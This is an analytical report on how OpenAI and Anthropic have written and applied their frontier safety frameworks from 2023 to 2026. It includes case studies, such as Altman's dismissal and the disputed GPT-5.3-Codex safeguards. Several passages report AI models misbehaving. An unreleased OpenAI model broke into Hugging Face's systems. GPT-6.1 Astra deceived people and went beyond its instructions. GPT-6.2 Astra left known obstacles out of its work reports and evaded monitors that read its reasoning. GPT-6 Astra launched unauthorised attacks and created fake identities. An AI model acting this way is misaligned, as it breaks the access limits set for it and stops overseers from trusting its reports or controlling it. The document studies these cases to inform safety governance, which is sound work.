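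Since May 2026, OpenAI has had two overlapping documents, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework. The latter is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the one required by the EU Code. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, with practices that go beyond the law. Both documents define the top cybersecurity level in almost the same words, but only the Preparedness Framework includes an order to "halt further development" at that level. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises only "appropriate" safeguards and no release while the remaining risk is unacceptable.

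OpenAI's strictest promise about dangerous cyber capabilities is therefore not in the document it names as its framework under California law. This is consistent with the incentive, but it is weak evidence that the law caused it. OpenAI did not change the Preparedness Framework when it published the California document, so it had not withdrawn the promise. A regulator might also argue that both documents count, because OpenAI states that together they describe its practices.

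The legal document is stricter in some respects. It covers harms that kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion, while the older document covers only those that cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also commits OpenAI to publishing material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. That would make it harder to weaken a promise unnoticed. Stelling and colleagues found that promises elsewhere had sometimes been weakened without a clear justification. But the legal document lists no levels for harmful manipulation, one of its four risk categories, and OpenAI calls its approach to that category exploratory. The fuller version that the EU Code requires may contain these levels.

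Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues scored its existing policy because they considered it more comprehensive. Two companies have thus kept a fuller voluntary policy alongside a legal one, which would let them be ambitious in the voluntary policy and cautious in the legal one. Companies can also loosen their wording without any threat of a fine. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025, months before California's law took effect.

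The clearest move towards exact wording in 2026 came after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company then made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its earlier Sol model. The system samples every piece of text a model produces, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and uses about 20% more computing. Staff no longer have to predict that a particular model will be dangerous before they monitor it, though someone still has to judge whether it is as capable as Sol.

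## AI company decisions under broad missions or disputed wording

Outsiders can compare an AI company's promises with its conduct only when a decision becomes public. Four such decisions at OpenAI, from 2023 to 2026, fell under wording that ranged from a one-sentence mission to a table of capability thresholds. People close to the company still disagree about what some of that wording required.

These cases cannot show how often a given kind of wording fails. There are only four, all from one company, and they are known because somebody complained, resigned or talked to a reporter. Suppose safety staff object to 40 launches and executives heed them 36 times. If reporters hear of all four failures but only one success, failures make up 80% of the known cases but only 10% of all cases. Most of the accounts come from OpenAI, its former staff or its critics, all of whom have something at stake.

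### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including the subsidiary that sold its products. OpenAI's mission is still worded as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and its 2018 charter added that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The board could dismiss the chief executive to protect that mission, but neither statement specified what conduct would justify a dismissal.

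On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Altman. Their public statement gave only one reason, that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and it included no examples. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many stood to lose money, because a planned sale of employees' shares depended on the company's survival. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

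According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". The directors could defend that position because a mission to benefit humanity does not require any particular company to exist. Employees could argue equally well that humanity was better off with OpenAI than without it, and the mission's wording could not settle the disagreement.

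The directors later explained the dismissal more fully. Helen Toner, who left the board, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that he had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, testified in a 2025 deposition that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He nevertheless signed the employees' letter three days after the dismissal.

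OpenAI's new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, and the company published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also noted that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, cited these findings when he answered Toner. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot compare its evidence with hers.

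The finding about discretion is that the standard allowed the board to dismiss Altman or keep him on the same facts. The new board, which had the same mission and a longer record to examine, declared its full confidence in him. Its disagreement with the old board is poor evidence that the dismissal was an arbitrary veto that depended on who happened to be a director. The new directors took their seats as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and by then they knew that dismissing him again might lead the staff to leave.

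The reversal is easier to explain by who held power than by the mandate's wording. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but could not keep the staff, and Microsoft was ready to employ them. If the mandate had required the board to dismiss any chief executive who misinformed it about a safety review, the directors would have had a reason to give employees on the first day and a finding of fact to support it. That might have changed some minds, but it would not have removed Microsoft's offer or the employees' financial interest in Altman's return.

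The case does not fit the ordinary meaning of neglect either, because the directors were not ignored after objecting to a product. They used their strongest power but could not make their decision last. If the lawyers were right about the motive, the dispute was not about product safety. Toner's account connects it more closely to safety, because a board cannot judge risks if the chief executive misinforms it about how staff assess them.

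### The promise of 20% of computing power

The second case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to find out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. In its announcement, OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Compute is the processing power that researchers need to train and test models, and every team at an AI company wants more of it.

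In July 2023, OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing capacity the company had "secured to date", which suggests capacity it already owned or had contracted for. The wording left open whether the team would get a fifth of that capacity every year or a fixed total spread over four years. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its members never learned how the company meant to calculate the share.

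Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and doubled it every year after that.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's capacity, spread over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| A fifth of the July 2023 capacity, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| A fifth of whatever the company has each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

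The most generous reading of OpenAI's pledge would give the team 15 times as much capacity as the least generous. Under the least generous reading, the team's share of the company's capacity would fall to 0.6% by the fourth year, and OpenAI could still claim to have kept the pledge.

Fortune's sources said that the team never came close to 20% under any reading they had considered, and that company leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more compute. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

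In his reply, Altman agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" but did not address the 20%. In July 2024 he wrote that OpenAI had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", and OpenAI told US senators much the same.

The original announcement gives this reading some support, since it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it also described the Superalignment team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of its current products. If the 20% covered both, the company could count computing used for filters and pre-release tests it would have run anyway. Under Altman's version, OpenAI may therefore be promising more computing without adding any capacity for long-term research.

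This is the clearest sign of neglect among the four cases, although each time the leaders turned down a request for processors, they overruled the team rather than ignored it. They appear to have neglected the promise itself, since nobody had to show how much of the 20% the team had received. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute the reports, and the anonymous sources may have shared the team's frustration.

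A more exact promise could have specified how many processor-hours the team would get each quarter and which executive had to deliver them. The team could then have proved a shortfall after three months. It would still have needed someone above the research leadership to act on the shortfall, because the people who allocated computing power were also responsible for the products competing for it.

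### The coding model and the missing safeguards

By 2026 OpenAI's wording was much more detailed, and the argument had shifted to what the details meant. On 5 February the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level and described the rating as a precaution. Altman was less guarded and called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

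The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged within days that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53, California's law on such frameworks. According to Fortune, the group said the rating called for safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place before deployment. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its operators, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, whereas safeguards against misuse stop outsiders from using an obedient model for an attack. The measures OpenAI announced at launch included safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced abilities.

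OpenAI rejected the Midas Project's reading but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It argued that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability and that the framework therefore did not require the safeguards.

The dispute arises from the layout of a table in the framework. One column describes the risks of a model rated High in cybersecurity, and the next lists the safeguards such a model requires. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column, in a sentence about models that could escape OpenAI's controls. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy, so read alone it supports the Midas Project's position.

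OpenAI's reading is plausible, however. The table pairs each risk with precautions against it, and a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to pose the risk these precautions address. Another part of the framework lists long-range autonomy separately and says OpenAI will decide later how such autonomy should affect deployment. A reader could infer that the company had not yet settled what it would require of models without that ability.

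Even on OpenAI's reading, the condition is hard to check. The framework lists long-range autonomy among its research categories, some of which it describes as needing more work "before they can be rigorously measured". The rule would then depend on two capability thresholds, not one as it seemed, and the second would rest heavily on the company's own judgement. The clause also applies to large-scale use inside OpenAI but gives no figure for "large-scale". To determine whether the company complied, an investigator would therefore need to know how widely its staff were using the model, as well as the date of the public release.

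OpenAI's explanation is weaker because the company published it in the safety report that accompanied the model, when it had already decided to launch. OpenAI could have moved the words about autonomy into the safeguards column before it had a model they applied to, much as Microsoft's teams settled their bug bar in advance. Publishing the interpretation with the launch was still better than leaving it unstated, because it gave critics something definite to dispute.

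OpenAI either ignored a trigger that had been met, as the Midas Project's account implies, or neglected nothing because the trigger had not been met. Neither account involves an arbitrary veto. The case most resembles the yellow traffic light experiment, in which some people who would not have broken a clear rule took advantage of an unclear one. But that comparison assumes that OpenAI chose its reading because that reading favoured the launch, and the public record does not show its motive.

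No official ruling on the allegation had become public by early December 2026. In July, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, Fortune reported that safety experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had the required protections against misalignment. The incident made the danger described in the table seem much more plausible. But it involved a later model, so it is not evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February.

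### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company had planned to release it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

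*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports two reasons that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave for shelving the model. It showed what the company considered high levels of deception, and it would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions. Jain explained the decision publicly, but under OpenAI's framework senior leadership makes the final decision on a release.

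The tests behind such a decision can be specific. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the previous model, lists tests of whether the model respects warnings, whether it deceives users about its coding work and how it behaves when its search tool is broken. Another test gives the model a planted opportunity to cheat on a difficult hacking problem. However, OpenAI's public explanation described high levels of deception without giving a score above which the company would refuse to release a model.

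The part of the Preparedness Framework that covers deception also sets no rate of deception at which a model must stay unreleased. It places deception in a research category called "Undermining Safeguards", and the listed response is to make the argument for the model's safeguards strong enough to withstand it. The framework's thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, all of which concern what a model can do.

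OpenAI was still writing its rules when it made the decision. On the same day, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for the evidence that developers should gather before continuing a large training run. In them, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that a framework to codify the practices is under way. The requirements that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet therefore seem to have combined specific tests with a broad standard for judging the results.

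Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November. On most alignment tests the new model performed about as well as the already released GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

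These results are consistent with OpenAI requiring a new model to be roughly no more deceptive than the last one it released. It did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more prone to deception than its predecessors, but it did release GPT-6.2 Astra, which was mostly no worse. However, OpenAI has not described its standard this way, and GPT-6.2 Astra would have failed a strict version of it, because leaving out obstacles is a form of deception. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests to tell whether OpenAI treated the two models alike.

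A bar of this kind could also loosen over time. If OpenAI accepted each new model as long as its rate of deception was no more than 10% above the previous model's, the rate could almost double in seven releases. Mowshowitz adds that the tests themselves may become less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, so he argues that similar scores probably mean OpenAI is doing worse.

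GPT-6.2 Astra also met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and was the first released model to reach High for self-improvement. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. Here the loosely worded standard stopped a launch, while the written capability thresholds led to more safeguards and a release. The release was partly by design, since the thresholds are meant to allow one once the safeguards are good enough. The case is still evidence against the idea that executives always ignore safety standards without numbers.

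The decision is more informative because it had commercial drawbacks for OpenAI. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the announcement came a day before the company's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson considered the suspicion that OpenAI wanted to advertise how powerful its model was, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. He thought the company had probably decided correctly, but called it "idiotic" to rely on such decisions, because a private company with every reason to release its best model had made this one alone.

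He also cited simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive software developers. The institute published its report on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A reviewer who gave those findings more weight might have wanted GPT-6 Astra withdrawn as well, or might have required its successor to deceive far less often than GPT-6 Astra did. Nothing public shows whether another reviewer at OpenAI would have passed GPT-6.1 Astra, so there is no evidence that the veto was either arbitrary or consistent.

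OpenAI's rules became more specific in November, mainly those on containing models during development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the GPT-6.2 report, divides its precautions between research, internal use and public release. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds.

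The automatic stop is a real if-then trigger, and it removes the chance that a manager will hesitate. It would not have determined what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model can mislead its users without leaving an isolated computer. OpenAI still needs a limit on deception in its tests, or people who will refuse a release even without such a limit.

David Robinson doubted that OpenAI's working habits left enough room for such refusals. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches before resigning after three and a half years at the company. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little time for care. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he sees the problem as the culture, not a missing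 rule.

Robinson's main argument, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), is that OpenAI learns by trial and error. It releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response, which he says "guarantees periodic failures". He believes these failures are growing as the systems become more capable, and gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

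He was well placed to see how launches worked, though he was also explaining why he had left. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra five days before his essay appeared, which shows that it did not always give in to launch pressure. That example does less to answer his argument about trial and error. The automatic stop for a model that reaches the internet covers a kind of failure OpenAI had already suffered at Hugging Face. If staff write each new trigger only after an incident, there will be no trigger in place the first time each kind of failure happens.

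## Anthropic's capability thresholds in use, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic wrote its first capability thresholds before any of its models had the abilities they described. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023 was the first frontier safety framework, according to Williams and Freund's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. By July 2026 the company had issued nine versions of the policy. It had acted on one major threshold and later dropped its promise to pause if safeguards were not ready.

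### How the policy worked

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic's models at the time needed ASL-2 safeguards. A model that crossed a capability threshold would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and the company would pause development and release if it could not put them in place. Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement of version 3.0 that it had defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more.

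Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out the procedure in the form it had when the company first activated ASL-3. One threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic compared what they could do using the model with what they could have done using the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year. The procedure had five steps:

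1. Anthropic fully tests a model that is notably more capable than the last one it fully tested, or that has had six months of accumulated improvements.
2. Staff write a report arguing that the model is far enough below each threshold.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the argument succeeds.
4. If it fails, the company treats the model as though it had crossed the threshold and introduces ASL-3 safeguards.
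5. If those are not ready, the company uses temporary measures that give the same assurance. Failing that, it withdraws the model or deletes its weights. It also pauses training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security is in place.

The fourth step requires the company to apply safeguards once it can no longer show that a model falls below the threshold, even if nobody has proved that the model is dangerous.

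The policy always had an escape clause. Williams and Freund report that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The clause in the second version was much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. This clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to pause as binding.

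### Small breaches and looser rules in 2024

Anthropic's public log of the policy includes a review of how well the company followed the first version (Anthropic, 2026). It completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. In one subject, staff did not design the tests to give the required safety margin, which was meant to give warning while a model was still well below the threshold. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses made its models meaningfully less safe.

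Anthropic responded by tracking its compliance better and loosening the rules. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months and replaced the fixed safety margin with informal forecasts. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that the model was far from the threshold.

Anthropic made these changes because it had found that the three-month deadline made teams rush and that new research made prescribed methods obsolete. Version 2.0 also dropped the first policy's requirement for stronger safeguards on a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. This ability instead led only to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that the level it originally chose did not justify ASL-3. The change may have corrected a misplaced threshold, but it also let the company develop models past that threshold without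 the safeguards it had first promised.

### The precautionary step to ASL-3

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025 without having established that those models could help a novice make a weapon. Its models were passing most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either.

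Anthropic supported a large trial of laboratory work to settle the question. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. In February 2026, nine months after the activation, the company still lacked compelling evidence in either direction. If it had promised to act only on proof of danger, it might still have been waiting. Because its trigger erred on the side of caution, it may also have put strict filters on models that did not need them.

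In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats its ASL-3 security standard had to cover. The earlier wording had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had standing access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access. Anthropic still had to guard against theft by employees without such access, such as recruiters, but not by an engineer who worked on the computers running the model.

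Anthropic described the revision as minor, but it affected the people best placed to steal a model, and it came when the company was about to need the standard or had just begun to apply it. Microsoft advised never making this kind of late change to its bug bar. The case for the change is that trustworthy engineers need access to do their jobs, and a company cannot quickly make it impossible for them to steal a model. But if Anthropic could not have met the earlier wording in time, the policy would have required temporary measures or a pause.

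### What a specific threshold achieved

Anthropic credits the policy with stronger protection against weapons-related misuse. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company developed increasingly accurate classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It found that it could meet the standard at a reasonable cost.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and led the policy's redesign. He believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse for weapons without something very like the RSP. Researchers prioritised classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to build them.

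He gives more of the credit to coordination. Engineers had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap and fast. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and decided which customers to exempt. Companies that sold access to Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Many of the people involved had other priorities and different ideas of what was dangerous. A written goal endorsed by the leadership gave them a common answer, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments to keep the work consistent.

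The threshold turned a general concern about weapons into tasks for particular teams, whereas the broad views of privacy in Ari Waldman's research barely reached engineers. Because there was a public report on the ASL-3 safeguards, when staff considered weakening a filter, colleagues would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

This evidence comes from the company and from an employee responsible for the policy, and it can't show how good the filters would have been without a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of the first RSP, and some other companies built filters against biological weapons. Anthropic sees this as a sign of its influence, but several companies could have taken similar measures because they feared the same scandal. Karnofsky himself was unsure whether the filters were worth all the effort put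 into them.

### Where the thresholds failed

Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event that it could use to urge governments and other companies to act. Instead, it found a "zone of ambiguity", where it could show neither that a model was safe nor that it was dangerous. This ambiguity was enough reason for Anthropic to impose safeguards on itself, but a weak basis for asking others to do the same.

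Anthropic employees interpreted even the defined ASL-3 security standard differently. According to Karnofsky, some thought it required Anthropic to prevent a skilled engineer with authorised access from stealing the model weights, while others thought it did not cover such people. He considered the first version unrealistic to meet in the time available. Under the second, he thought Anthropic would probably have met the standard even without one of its main security projects, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems.

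Karnofsky still thought that the standard had helped the company build up its security staff and skills. But he worried that it had concentrated effort on protecting model weights at the expense of routine improvements that would have guarded against many kinds of attack. Repair deadlines for some software flaws similarly draw effort away from flaws without deadlines.

The higher thresholds had a different problem. One of them, called AI R&D-5, concerned AI that dramatically speeds up the development of better AI. Version 2.2 gave it a number, based on "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic estimated the average yearly growth between 2018 and 2024 by multiplying three factors:

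- growth in computing power: 4.2 times a year
- more efficient training methods: 2.8 times
- improvements made after the main training: 3 times

The product is about 35 times a year, so two years of progress is 35 × 35, or 1,225 times, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. A model would reach the threshold if the company observed or projected growth of that size in a single year.

The number is uncertain because Anthropic described the third factor as an informal estimate. Two years of progress would come to about 550 times if that factor were 2 and about 2,200 times if it were 4, so doubling this one input quadruples the threshold.

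The policy defined the safeguards even less precisely. It required at least "ASL-4" security at this threshold, to protect model weights from theft by states, but left the details to a future update. Anthropic could therefore estimate when it would need the safeguards without knowing exactly what they were.

### Pressure to find models below the line

Karnofsky's most serious criticism is about how these higher levels affected the company's judgement. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would cross one of the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights against states by then, short of pausing development, perhaps for years, or releasing models only in very limited settings. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he expected it to bring little public benefit.

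He reports that staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards would be ready in time, and that he felt it too. He did not think they had made unreasonable decisions. The earlier worked example of shaded scores illustrates the same danger.

His testimony supports the redesign he led, which is a reason for caution. But it also embarrasses his employer, and he had promoted the original design, so he was criticising his own work. Outsiders cannot check how strong the pressure was or whether it altered a result.

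In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In the same statement, Anthropic said that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. A stricter reader might have said that Anthropic could no longer show this. The practical difference was probably small, because Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar document, as well as ASL-3 security.

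The policy's rule of acting when in doubt worked well for weapons filters because the consequences of a false alarm were tolerable. When the same rule applied to a threshold whose safeguards might take years to put in place, a false alarm could be ruinous, which gave the people assessing the evidence a strong reason to conclude that they were not in doubt.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for a year, starting before the company activated ASL-3. Much of the new policy separates what Anthropic promises to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

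| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Temporary measures, then withdrawal of the model and a pause in training | No commitment to pause |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | ASL-4, named but not defined | A recommendation that all developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely |
| Protecting weights against theft by states | Required at AI R&D-5 | Recommended for the whole industry |
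| Other developers are less careful | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic starts from lower safeguards and adds stronger ones if others do, or if it has a clear lead |
| AI that replaces an entry-level researcher | A threshold with its own requirements | No separate threshold |
| Plans for future safeguards | Periodic public updates | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with specific public goals, which are not binding |
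| Reports | Mainly on the abilities and safeguards of particular models | Risk Reports every three to six months on overall risk, including some unreleased models |

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it had strong evidence that they were more effective and it could match them at a similar cost.

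Anthropic's main argument for dropping the pause was that one careful developer cannot control the total risk. If Anthropic stopped while others carried on, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the least careful companies would set the pace. It also cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its old promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

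Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concedes that the situation in which a careful developer pauses and others race ahead "has not yet arisen". The company therefore removed the promise before facing the conflict it feared. Karnofsky preferred this timing because a company that abandons a rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient teaches its competitors to do the same. However, the early change also meant that nobody found out whether Anthropic would have kept the promise.

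### The dispute over removing the pause

Critics of the change distrust flexibility in a company that earns money from its models. They argue that if no rule requires a pause, executives who want to release a model can persuade themselves that the risk is acceptable without violating a loosely worded policy. In their view, a commitment is useful mainly when the company would rather not keep it. Karnofsky accepted this as a fair but limited point.

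He replied that a badly chosen commitment also does harm. It can tie a company to measures that no longer reduce risk much, and staff who find a requirement unreasonable will satisfy its wording but neglect its purpose. He thought people work hardest towards a goal that is ambitious but achievable, as a runner may get a better time by chasing a personal best than a world record. In his experience, the old policy had worked mostly because missing a public goal would embarrass the company and annoy its leaders. A Roadmap of public goals could keep that pressure without the threat of a pause.

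The weapons filters support his argument, since Anthropic reached a difficult goal. The argument is weaker for a danger that no available safeguard can control. The old policy was based on how much protection would make the risk acceptable, while the Roadmap is based partly on what the company can achieve. Anthropic could therefore meet every goal on the Roadmap and still have a model that was too dangerous to release.

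Karnofsky also acknowledged that the policy requires Roadmaps and Risk Reports but does little to ensure they are good. He hoped that conscientious staff would produce good ones and outsiders would then press other companies to match them. A company without such staff could publish both documents and change nothing, which is the symbolic compliance that Lauren Edelman described.

Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They worried mainly that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They thought it would cause less alarm if Anthropic called the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and still justified a release than if it broke an explicit promise. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would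 pause, and the escape clause meant that it never strictly had to.

They thought that if Anthropic had kept the promise, it could have either paused and fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to claim that its own contribution to the risk was small. They preferred an open change of policy to either option. They valued the Risk Reports, particularly for covering unreleased models, but pointed out that the company still set its own goals and judged its own progress.

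They also suggested firmer promises that would have placed little burden on Anthropic, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. Immature science does not explain why Anthropic left these out, nor does it explain the governance gaps in other companies' frameworks.

### Progress on the goals and the first outside reviews

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought it appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that receives the company's risk assessments, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its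 policy page on 2 December.

Anthropic met some of its Roadmap goals quickly. By early April it had launched its ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching the projects was an easy goal to meet, and the company replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects.

A harder goal was for Anthropic to find weaknesses in its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who get past the filters. Anthropic was only moderately confident of doing this by 1 January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met the goal on 6 October, after building an automated system and comparing its findings with those of bounties run between April and September. This is good evidence for Karnofsky's view that achievable goals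 get done, although the company both wrote the goal and judged the result. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the October Roadmap also set a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

The Risk Reports give outsiders more to examine than a list of goals does. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its case about misaligned models into eight claims. One is that a severe, hidden and pervasive fault in a model's aims is "very unlikely". Another is that the company would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such a fault existed. Readers can see that much of the conclusion depends on the first claim and focus on the evidence for it.

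METR, which had access to private data, reviewed another part of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and so doubted the report's conclusion about that threshold.

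Readers cannot easily judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain, so the test results did not settle the question even for people with close access.

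### A threshold declared in a prospectus

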